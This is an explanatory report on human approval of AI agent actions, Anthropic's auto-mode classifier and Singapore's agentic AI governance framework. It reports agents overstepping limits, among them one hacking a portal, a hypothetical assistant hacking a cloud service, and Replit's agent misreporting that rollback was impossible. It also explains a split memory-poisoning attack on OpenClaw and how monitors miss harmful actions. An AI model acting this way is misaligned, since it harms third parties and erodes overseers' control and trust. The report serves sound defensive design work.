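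Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules for four kinds of action before the day began. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Few of the rules were permissive. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

People can also miss errors while feeling sure of their work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the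 others. Skill in Python was associated with better results, but experience with agents was not.

In this experiment, programmers reviewed finished code, which gave them more time and material than a permission prompt does. Six tasks are too few to wear people out, so the misses look more like automation bias, or too much faith in passing tests. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but caution after a failure doesn't seem to last long.

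An agent under an attacker's control is even harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that 8.6% of participants noticed such an agent misleading them, compared with 25% when alerts interrupted their work.

### Older findings on automation

Automation bias and habituation were concerns long before AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. Later research found that people monitor reliable systems less closely and may defer to their recommendations instead of looking for other evidence. Salerno and colleagues review studies of phone permissions and security warnings, which found that people paid limited attention at first and less after repeated exposure.

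This work makes the results with agents unsurprising, but it can't be used to estimate the numbers for agents. A phone prompt covers access to a fixed resource, such as the camera, while a coding agent may propose a command that the developer has never seen. The reason to refuse may also come from several steps earlier, as in the invoice example.

### The load on one reviewer

The expected number of harmful actions that get past a reviewer is the number of prompts times the share that are harmful times the chance of missing each one. An imaginary team of ten developers who each answer 200 prompts a day for 100 working days would answer 200,000 prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so at that rate each developer would see roughly one prompt every 70 seconds. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and half of the harmful actions are irreversible,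 the team would face 200 harmful actions, 100 of them irreversible.

The table compares asking for approval of every action with asking only about irreversible ones, which are assumed to be 5% of the total. It takes the chances of catching a harmful action from experiments: 5% after many prompts and 17% early in a session for Anthropic's testers, and 76% for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. The reading times are medians from the same study.

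| | Ask about everything | Ask only about irreversible actions | Ask only about irreversible actions and show the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per developer per day | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of catching a harmful action | 5% | 17% | 76% |
| Irreversible harmful actions that get through, out of 100 | 95 | 83 | 24 |
| Reversible harmful actions that get through, out of 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
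| Reading time per developer per day | 54 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Removing 95% of the prompts lets five more reversible actions through and stops twelve more irreversible ones. This is a good trade for a tired reviewer but much less attractive for a careful one. A reviewer who catches 60% of everything, about the rate in Yan's ask-every-time group, would let 40 reversible actions through if asked about all of them and 100 if asked about none.

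The 76% is the least certain figure. Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, and people probably check more carefully when harmful requests are common than when they appear once in a hundred prompts. The prompt also relies on monitoring software to identify the consequence. In a separate test the software detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer would get no help with the rest.

Someone other than the agent should also decide which actions are irreversible. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible when it was not. If an agent instead mistook a permanent deletion for a reversible one, the deletion would run without a prompt. Being able to reverse an action is also of little use until somebody notices that it needs reversing.

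### Ways to reduce approval fatigue

Many developers have turned off permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them. Turning them off takes no effort but offers no protection, so any alternative has to be convenient enough that developers will use it instead.

Narrow allow rules can remove routine requests, but they also let through whatever they wrongly cover. People may not make better decisions on the prompts that remain. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model screened the 18 actions and passed only ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People in this group still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. However, a session of 18 actions is too short to show much relief from fatigue.

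A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine and the network. It is a deterministic control, so it doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Anthropic says sandboxes require maintenance because each new capability must be configured, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. The agent can also still do damage inside the sandbox, such as deleting a week's work.

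With **plan approval**, the agent presents its plan, and a person approves the whole of it before work starts. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A plan shows the reviewer the purpose of the work, which a single command does not. But the person approves the plan before anyone knows the exact commands, and the agent may depart from it when something goes wrong. Plan approval therefore also needs a runtime control.

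In automated review, a model decides whether to approve each action instead of a person. It does not get tired, but it makes its own mistakes, and the user has to trust whoever built it.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow.

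Actions that run without review include reading and searching files, anything covered by a narrow allow rule, and edits inside the project folder, which developers can check and undo through version control. Auto mode sets aside the very broad allow rules that many users have written. Everything else goes to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, tuned to flag doubtful cases, clears most actions. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding.

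The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and keeps instructions hidden in web pages out of the classifier's view. The classifier judges each action against the user's request and earlier tool calls, which provide some of the context that a single approval prompt leaves out. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

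Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions when it built the system:

- The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents.
- It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but mislabelled it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, is not permission to overwrite its history. The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of these cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions, and that trade-off applies to users who keep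 the default.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, who blocked 13.6%. The testers caught six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. In the imaginary team, an 89% catch rate would let through 22 of the 200 harmful actions. A 0.4% false alarm rate would block about 800 harmless ones, most of which would need only a retry.

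Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The classifier missed 12% of attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

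Auto mode is clearly better than a developer who clicks "approve" without reading. Anthropic says it is arguably worse than a developer who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its default leaves developers responsible for the most important actions, which they have to recognise without a prompt. A company can make those actions easier to recognise by separating development from the live system, as Replit did.

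## Singapore's framework: limits, identity and permissions

In Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the organisation first decides what an agent will be able to do, before anyone uses it or is asked to approve its actions.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's (MDDI) launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The framework builds on a general one for AI from 2020. After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the risks of multi-agent systems and third-party agents among the main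 additions.

The framework is voluntary. It is guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule by doing so. It has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions:

1. Judge an agent's risks and limit them before putting it to use.
2. Give people clear responsibility for the agent and the means to oversee it.
3. Build in technical safeguards, then test and monitor the agent.
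4. Provide users with the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

Most of the advice on limits, identity and permissions belongs to the first dimension, and the third adds technical detail.

IMDA illustrates its advice with cases that companies and government agencies reported themselves, not with measured trials. The accounts from Dayos, OCBC, MSD and Terminal 3 describe the controls each company chose, but none reports how often the agent made mistakes or compares results with and without the controls. MDDI had also invited cases that "demonstrate how agentic AI can be responsibly deployed", so organisations were unlikely to submit failures. The cases are good evidence that companies can build these controls, but poor evidence of how well the controls work.

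### Rating an agent's risk

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood. It lists factors for each, with examples.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, especially if it keeps them in memory between sessions |
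| External systems | Uses only internal or sandboxed tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Scope of actions | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Writes to the database, or can operate a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses and carries out every step |
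| Task complexity | Picks out action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Exposure to external systems | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Third-party supply | Comes from an in-house team with full visibility | Comes from a vendor that discloses little about how it works |
| System complexity | Works alone through a fixed sequence | Works with other agents that decide together and hand over tasks |

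External systems appear under both headings because an agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests, and can also take in hostile instructions from them. An agent that reads the web but can't send anything out or change any records is easy to attack, though the attacker gains little.

The list has no weights or thresholds, so two companies could rate the same agent differently and both follow the framework. That is reasonable for guidance that has to cover banks as well as IT help desks, but a company that already wants to deploy an agent could talk itself into a low rating.

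The incidents in Australia and Philadelphia suggest that rating an agent by its assignment can understate its risk. Somebody rating OpenAI's medical-spending agent this way might have classed it as a reader of public information, which would score low on most of the impact factors. But the agent had enough internet access to break into a government portal. A deployer should rate an agent by everything its tools allow, including actions the task doesn't require.

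An organisation can sometimes respond to a high risk rating by not using an agent, since IMDA points out that conventional software with fixed steps serves some tasks better. For other tasks, the organisation adds limits and then judges whether the risk that inevitably remains is tolerable. Because the framework is voluntary, the organisation makes that judgement alone, even when the risk falls on outsiders such as Services Australia or the Philadelphia police.

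### Tracing untrusted data

Rating gives a general picture of an agent. Threat modelling adds detail about specific attacks by working out the sequence of steps an attacker could take. IMDA names three common threats to agents: poisoning their memory, misusing their tools and compromising their privileges. It recommends taint tracing, which maps an agent's workflows to show where untrusted data can travel.

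The method is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and keeps the company's payment records up to date.

1. The security team marks every source that an outsider can write to, which here means incoming emails and their attachments.
2. It follows that material through the system. The text enters the model's working material, and the agent may save parts of it to memory or pass them to another agent.
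3. It looks for places where the material could influence an important tool call, such as changing a supplier's bank account number.
4. It puts a control on that route. The team could take away the agent's permission to edit bank details, or require an employee to confirm any change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

Memory makes tracing harder because an attack can arrive in pieces. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), on an agent platform called OpenClaw, describes two instructions that an attacker plants at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks like ordinary office advice, and a filter that checks messages one at a time may pass both. When the agent next writes a financial report, it follows both instructions and sends the data out.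 A team that traced the route from incoming messages through memory to the export tool could block it without recognising either message as hostile.

For detailed methods, IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). On 17 June 2026, after a public consultation from October to December 2025, the CSA published *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. IMDA's framework, last updated on 5 June, still cites the consultation draft.

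The addendum is for system owners, who have to secure a particular system. It bases the assessment on what the agent can do, uses workflow maps to find points an attacker could exploit, and sets out controls for each stage of development. CSA works through examples with different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

This kind of map can include only the routes people have thought of. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open new ones, as can an employee who connects another tool. IMDA therefore advises organisations to update the threat model regularly.

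### Why fixed limits come before prompts

IMDA recommends limiting which tools and systems an agent can use, how autonomously it can act and how much it can affect. For example, an agent for the IT help desk and one for personnel matters have no reason to share access to tools and systems. A standard operating procedure reduces autonomy by setting the steps in advance. Isolating the agent's environment and having a way to take the agent offline limit the damage when something goes wrong.

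Each of these limits could be either a sentence in the agent's prompt or a rule in the software around it. The framework favors software rules, partly because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Different users also write different prompts, so a company that relies on them ends up with a different policy for each user. A system-level rule applies to everyone in the same way, and the company can change it in one place.

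The deployer gives an agent a read-only connection to a database instead of telling it to leave the database unchanged. If a payment must follow an identity check, ordinary software blocks the payment until the check is complete. IMDA also suggests strict input formats for tools, a list of trusted MCP servers that the agent may contact, and structured messages between agents in place of free text. Free text could carry stray instructions from one agent to the next. Where only a softer limit is possible, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

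OCBC, a Singaporean bank, limits its agents' autonomy. Staff at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, write memos explaining where a client's wealth came from. Agents now draft these memos from the client's tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. The agents can start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot make credit, onboarding or risk decisions.

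These limits keep the agents from accepting a client, but a bad draft can still influence the person who does. If an agent overlooks a gap in the client's income, the memo may still seem complete. OCBC has people check the documents and approve the result, so catching such an error depends largely on how well they review it.

The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, bases its checks on an agent's "level of agency". It defines five levels, using factors such as the agent's permissions, the data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at the highest levels get a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD was still building a gateway to enforce policy while agents run, and intends to have it in place before allowing the higher levels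 of autonomy.

MSD also restricts agents built into other companies' software, which by default can act only within the vendor's product. The vendor has presumably tested the agent there, but nobody may have tested how it behaves in another company's system. The restriction makes automation somewhat less convenient for MSD, since work that crosses two products is often what people most want to automate. It is still a sensible default for a buyer that can't inspect the agent, and it works even if the vendor's model doesn't follow instructions.

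### Identity and authority

If an agent uses an employee's login, the company's records can't show which of them acted. IMDA wants every agent to have an identity of its own, with these properties:

- It is unique, and the agent can prove it cryptographically, using a secret key instead of a name that anyone could type.
- It leads to somebody accountable: a human user, a department or a supervising agent.
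- It distinguishes between capacities, so that records show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.
- One central system issues it and keeps track of it and its permissions, which lets the organisation spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

A cryptographic identity would have helped in the simulated company where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The agent could still have changed its display name, but the records would have tied its actions to the same key before and after the change. The central catalogue addresses what IMDA calls agent sprawl. Employees create agents for a project, and the agents keep their access after it ends because nobody remembers that they exist.

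The option of tying an agent to a supervising agent is useful only if the supervising agent is itself tied to a person or a department, because software can't be held responsible for a loss.

Identity establishes which agent is acting, and authority determines what it may do. Besides least privilege, IMDA advises limiting permissions to a limited time or a single session, with a defined process for requesting more. The agent should not be able to transfer its permissions, and the organisation should record who delegated what.

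As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If a personnel assistant can see leave records but not salaries, an agent working for that assistant can't open the salary file either. Without this rule, any employee could use an agent to get around their own restrictions.

The rule only caps an agent's permissions at those of its user, so an agent that copies all of them complies with the rule while breaking least privilege. This matters most when the user is a senior manager or a system administrator, because an agent asked only to book a meeting room may then also be able to delete half the company's records.

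These controls would not catch a leak in which each step is permitted, like the one Kaptein and colleagues describe, but narrower permissions make such leaks rarer.

### Shared agents and sub-agents

IMDA presents these rules as interim best practice because existing identity systems can't fully implement them. One gap is that most systems fix permissions in advance, but an agent's needs may become clear only partway through a task, as when the expenses agent had to look up a hotel cap. Opening the whole shared drive beforehand would give the agent too much access, and asking a person to approve each file would bring back the frequent prompts that tire people out. An ideal system would adjust permissions during the task to suit its context, risk and purpose.

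A harder case is an agent that serves several people with different rights. Suppose a finance director and a trainee use the same agent, and only the director may see salaries. The company has three options, each with a flaw:

- If the agent holds everything that either user may see, the trainee can get salaries by asking for them.
- If it holds only what both may see, the director can't use it for payroll.
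- If its rights change with whoever is asking, it may still remember a salary from the director's session and repeat it to the trainee.

The last option is the best, provided the company separates both the agent's memory and its permissions by user. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, saw leaks between users with different rights as a key risk of its internal agent.

Agents that create other agents cause a different problem. An agent researching a purchase might start five sub-agents, one for each supplier, and some of those might start more. If they all use the parent's credential, the records can't show which one acted, and the identities are no longer unique. If each gets its own, the central system has to issue identities as fast as agents can create sub-agents, and somebody has to decide what each one may do. Creating sub-agents also conflicts somewhat with the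 advice that an agent's authority should be non-transferable, because handing over part of a task generally means handing over some of the access it requires.

Authentication systems, which confirm who is making a request, typically assume a single individual, and that assumption fails in both cases. IMDA mentions several projects that could help, such as commercial identity systems for agents and the addition to MCP of OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account. In the meantime, a deployer can avoid much of the difficulty by running a separate agent for each level of access and barring agents from creating sub-agents unless the task needs them. Any sub-agent should have no more access than its parent.

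### Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, a business-software company headquartered in Singapore, provides the most detailed case on deciding how much an agent may do. It sells Hero, a platform for automating work in accounting, personnel, procurement and IT. Dayos used Hero to build an agent for its own IT help desk and retired its ServiceNow ticketing software. The change took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

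Every internal IT request now goes to the agent, which reads the ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the system went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

1. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
2. Can anyone undo the action?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type into one of three tiers.

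| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tickets | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Severity | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Limited |
| Examples | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions |
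| What the agent does | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user agrees | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | Nothing |
| Who decides | The user who sent the ticket | A qualified engineer | People, without the agent |

Of every 1,000 tickets, the agent closes about 600 without an engineer, prepares 300 for an engineer's decision and leaves 100 alone. In Tier 2, it reads logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes a summary, but it can't carry out the fix until the engineer approves it. For Tier 1, Dayos records how the agent classified each ticket and its level of confidence, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in practice.

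The arrangement saves engineers' attention for the tickets where mistakes would do the most harm. Keeping the agent out of Tier 3 means the worst cases never depend on a tired reviewer catching its mistakes.

The third question is the least straightforward because the same score can support opposite decisions, depending on the other two answers. When review is impractical, it makes sense to let the agent proceed if a mistake would do little harm, but the agent should not do the job at all if a mistake would be serious. A company that borrowed the questions and simply added up the points could therefore make seriously wrong decisions. Dayos does not give the formula it used.

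Tier 1 also looks less safe than its label suggests. The person who requests the agent's help also confirms its solution. They will notice if a reset password doesn't work, but they have no reason to object when they are given access to a confidential folder they asked for. Dayos can revoke that access after an audit, but the person may already have read the files. An impostor who obtains a password reset may also do lasting damage before the next audit.

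The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 3 is unclear for access requests, since granting one usually changes someone's permissions, and changes to permissions belong in Tier 3. Much depends on how the agent classifies the ticket. Dayos could make the boundary firmer with a fixed rule, such as withholding from the agent any credential for changing permissions on sensitive systems. The agent then couldn't make the change even if it misread a Tier 3 request as Tier 1. Dayos doesn't say in its account whether it has done this.

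### Terminal 3 limits a payroll agent

Dayos keeps its agent away from the riskiest tasks. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, lets an agent run its monthly payroll and builds the agent's limits into its credentials. The work includes salaries, compulsory government contributions and expense claims, and ends with a bank transfer.

Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that covers only that month's cycle. It specifies which employees' records the agent can use, the contribution rates, and the limits and eligible categories for expenses. It also caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. This closely follows the framework's rules on authority, because a named person delegates specific powers that end with the payroll cycle.

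Salaries, bank details and employees' ID numbers stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that isolates data and code from the rest of the machine. Calculations on this data happen there too. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any flags, so it can coordinate the payroll without access to anyone's salary.

The same protected environment checks every action the agent proposes against the credential. If an action falls outside the limits, the system blocks it and records the attempt in a log designed to reveal tampering. An attacker who fooled the model into requesting a transfer above the maximum would still fail, because the model cannot influence the check.

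In its account of the case, IMDA concludes that the design eliminates the risk of sensitive data leaking from the agent's working material. That is a fair conclusion about the working material, since the agent never receives the data. But the protected environment still holds the data, so its security becomes more important.

The spending limit is also looser than it may seem. Suppose base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, which allows a transfer of up to $525,000. Overpaying one employee by $6,000 could stay within that limit, as could sending the right amount to the wrong account. The limit caps the total loss, but catching errors within it depends on other checks, such as comparing account details before payment. Terminal 3 also sells this kind of data-protection technology, so the case serves as advertising for the company.

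### OpenClaw's broad defaults

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for running an AI agent as a personal assistant. Users reach the agent through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can read their files, write emails and run programs. OpenClaw began as a hobby project and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA drew its advice partly from government agencies and companies that had experimented with it, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

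By default, an OpenClaw agent has all the privileges of the user account that installed it. It can open any file the user can, including stored passwords and access keys, unless someone turns on a sandbox. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access. In a shared chat channel, the agent may accept instructions from anyone present, which breaks the link between its actions and a person entitled to authorise them.

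The surrounding software also had vulnerabilities. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and more than 10 rated critical. IMDA notes that later versions fixed many of these but that new ones kept appearing. Users can also extend the agent with "skills", which are files of instructions and code that other people publish. By mid-February, the security firm Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills on a single marketplace.

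It advises organisations not to use the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data, and not to install it on anyone's main computer. A separate device or cloud machine is safer. A container, which separates programs that share one operating system, may not be enough by itself because software can sometimes escape from it. The agent should have its own accounts with few privileges and should never use an administrator account.

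IMDA also recommends using several narrow agents instead of one that can do everything. An attacker who takes over the calendar agent then can't reach the company's code. But IMDA also considers multi-agent systems more complex and therefore more likely to go wrong, and each additional agent is another identity to manage. Splitting an agent reduces risk only if the parts are separate. If the coding agent obeys free-text requests from the calendar agent, the attacker can still reach the code.

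Even a dedicated password is safer if the agent never sees it. IMDA describes a method that works roughly like this:

1. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder where the password or key would go.
2. The request passes through a proxy, a program that handles all of the agent's outgoing traffic and checks whether it may contact that service.
3. The proxy takes the real credential from a secure store, adds it and forwards the request.
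4. The credential works only for a narrow purpose and a short time, and the system revokes it after use.

Nobody can trick the agent into disclosing a key it doesn't have. A manipulated agent can still send a harmful request that the proxy permits, so the proxy's rules need to be as narrow as the task allows.

IMDA recommends putting the emergency stop, the rules on outgoing traffic and the logs on a separate control plane that the agent cannot reach, because an agent that can switch these off is not contained. The software should also enforce approval for anything irreversible. An instruction in OpenClaw's settings can tell the agent when to ask permission, but an attacker may bypass it and the agent may "forget" it.

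These restrictions remove some of OpenClaw's appeal. For example, an assistant that can't read its owner's email can do little to help manage it. IMDA accepts that people will trade some safety for usefulness, but asks them to do so deliberately rather than rely on default settings they never looked at.

The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) followed with its own warning about OpenClaw on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*. Newer variants such as Nvidia's NemoClaw are meant to be more secure, but CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* tells organisations to verify that for themselves. It also says that after an attack they should rebuild the agent from a clean copy instead of restarting it, and check its memory and any connected services. A restarted agent would still follow any instructions an attacker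 had planted in its memory.

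## Singapore's framework: responsibility, human checkpoints and monitoring

Even a well-confined agent will sometimes misuse its access, so the rest of Singapore's framework deals with the people responsible for it. IMDA holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. This is hard to arrange because several companies may have supplied parts of the agent, and the person who approves its actions may have stopped reading them.

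### Who controls which part of an agent

The framework's supply chain runs from model developers through the providers of tools, platforms and finished systems to the deployer and its users. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out what each party can and cannot control. It is a discussion paper from a working group of more than 20 people, most of them lawyers.

| | Controls | Does not control |
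|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in safeguards | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider | How the tool works and who may use it | When an agent decides to use it |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, security, the models and apps it hosts | The agents that customers build |
| System provider | The agent's design, standing instructions, tools and approval features | How the deployer uses it, and the deployer's data |
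| Deployer | Purpose, permissions, extra safeguards, oversight procedures | Design flaws in a system it bought, outages of outside tools |
| User | Instructions, approvals, reliance on the result | Design flaws and outages |

One company can fill several roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

The working group thought responsibility should generally follow control, access to information and closeness to users. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse illegal acts but can't know that a clinic will connect it to patients' records. The clinic can see that risk but can't retrain the model, so the group would have the developer deal with general risks and the clinic with its own. Some members wanted developers to take more responsibility, since they have the most control over how a model behaves.

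### Duties inside the organisation

IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for, what data agents may see and how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

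PwC Singapore, part of the accounting and consulting network, divided responsibility in a similar way for agents that draft sections of internal reports. Its technology risk team advises on controls. Its AI Factory builds and maintains the system and monitors the underlying model for changes. Staff check and approve each draft before using it. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the system's responsible use and confirms that it serves a legitimate purpose.

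The owner is a useful addition to IMDA's four groups because it is often unclear which team is responsible for a failure. Suppose a model update leads the agent to misread a regulation, the AI Factory misses the change and a reviewer approves the draft. The AI Factory and the reviewer can blame each other, but the owner still has to answer for the report. The owner also needs the power to suspend the agent, which PwC's account does not mention, because otherwise the owner may only be there to take the blame.

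### What to obtain from suppliers

A deployer that buys an agent can't assign duties to the supplier's staff, so it has to rely on the contract. IMDA advises using it to settle who is responsible for what, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. The deployer should also ask the supplier what the agent can do and how it handles data. IMDA recommends requesting narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and data access.

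If the supplier refuses, the deployer can find another supplier, build its own agent or limit what the supplier's agent does, for example by withholding sensitive data. A small company may have only these options, since it can rarely negotiate with a large supplier.

Advance notice of model changes would also be worth asking for, because a deployer can't retest an agent if it doesn't know that the agent has changed. So would a deadline for reporting incidents, given how long OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach.

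### What "accountable" means

The framework is voluntary, so "accountable" describes good organisational practice. IMDA can't fine a company for failing to name an owner for its agent, and the framework gives an injured customer no new right to sue. When the framework appeared in January, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection law still applied.

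Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026) confirms that Singapore has no general AI law, so liability comes from existing law. Statutes such as those on data protection apply whether a company acts through an employee or an AI agent. Contracts can allocate losses in advance, but usually only the parties can enforce them. Someone who is harmed by an agent and has no contract to rely on would probably have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote.

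The working group tested this on an imaginary case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask her before any high-impact action. The cloud service holding her details is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the service, disrupting it and exposing other customers' documents. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

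The victims would struggle to recover their losses. The company that supplied the agent may have had too distant a relationship with them to owe a duty of care. The company, the model developer and Alice may also all have taken reasonable precautions. The agent's training, its design and Alice's instructions all contributed to what it did, and separating their effects would require expensive technical evidence. A court might also find the loss too remote, because hacking a server is very different from booking a class.

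Some members answered the last point by noting that the law generally requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, not how it came about. A company with a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it can't foresee the agent stealing. This argument seems sound for an agent with a narrow job but helps less with a general-purpose assistant, which could cause many types of harm. Others argued that everyone knows agents act unpredictably, so those who build and use them accept the risk. That argument goes too far by itself, since it would make almost any harm foreseeable.

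Contract law has a similar gap. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure at the exchange. The court let the trades stand because the programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. A test of the programmer's knowledge suits software that follows fixed rules but is much harder to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

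Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that a British legal statement reached much the same conclusion. The group also discussed strict liability, which would compensate victims without proof of fault. Supporters said it would spare victims technical disputes, while critics feared open-ended liability that treated careful and careless companies alike. The paper makes no recommendation, but it mentions a more modest reform: requiring companies to keep records that claimants can use as evidence.

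The law was still unsettled in late 2026. In October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that an official advisory issued on 6 November warned users that they may be liable for what their personal agents do, depending on the circumstances. Banks face closer supervision than other deployers.

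### When an agent must stop and ask

IMDA recommends human checkpoints in four situations:

- **High stakes:** the agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that could create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions:** it is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour:** it tries to open a database outside its job, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
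- **Limits set by the user:** it wants to spend more than an amount the user has chosen.

A deployer can build in the first two by listing the tools and records that require approval. Unusual behaviour is harder to define because the deployer must first know what is normal. A new agent has no history to compare against, and a rule based on the median route would stop every delivery to a remote village. Users can set limits that add checkpoints, but they can't remove the organisation's own.

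In IMDA's view, an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. But a short request can omit the reason to refuse, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. "Send the auditor a file containing 400 customer invoices" is more useful than "Send report.csv to the auditor" and not much longer.

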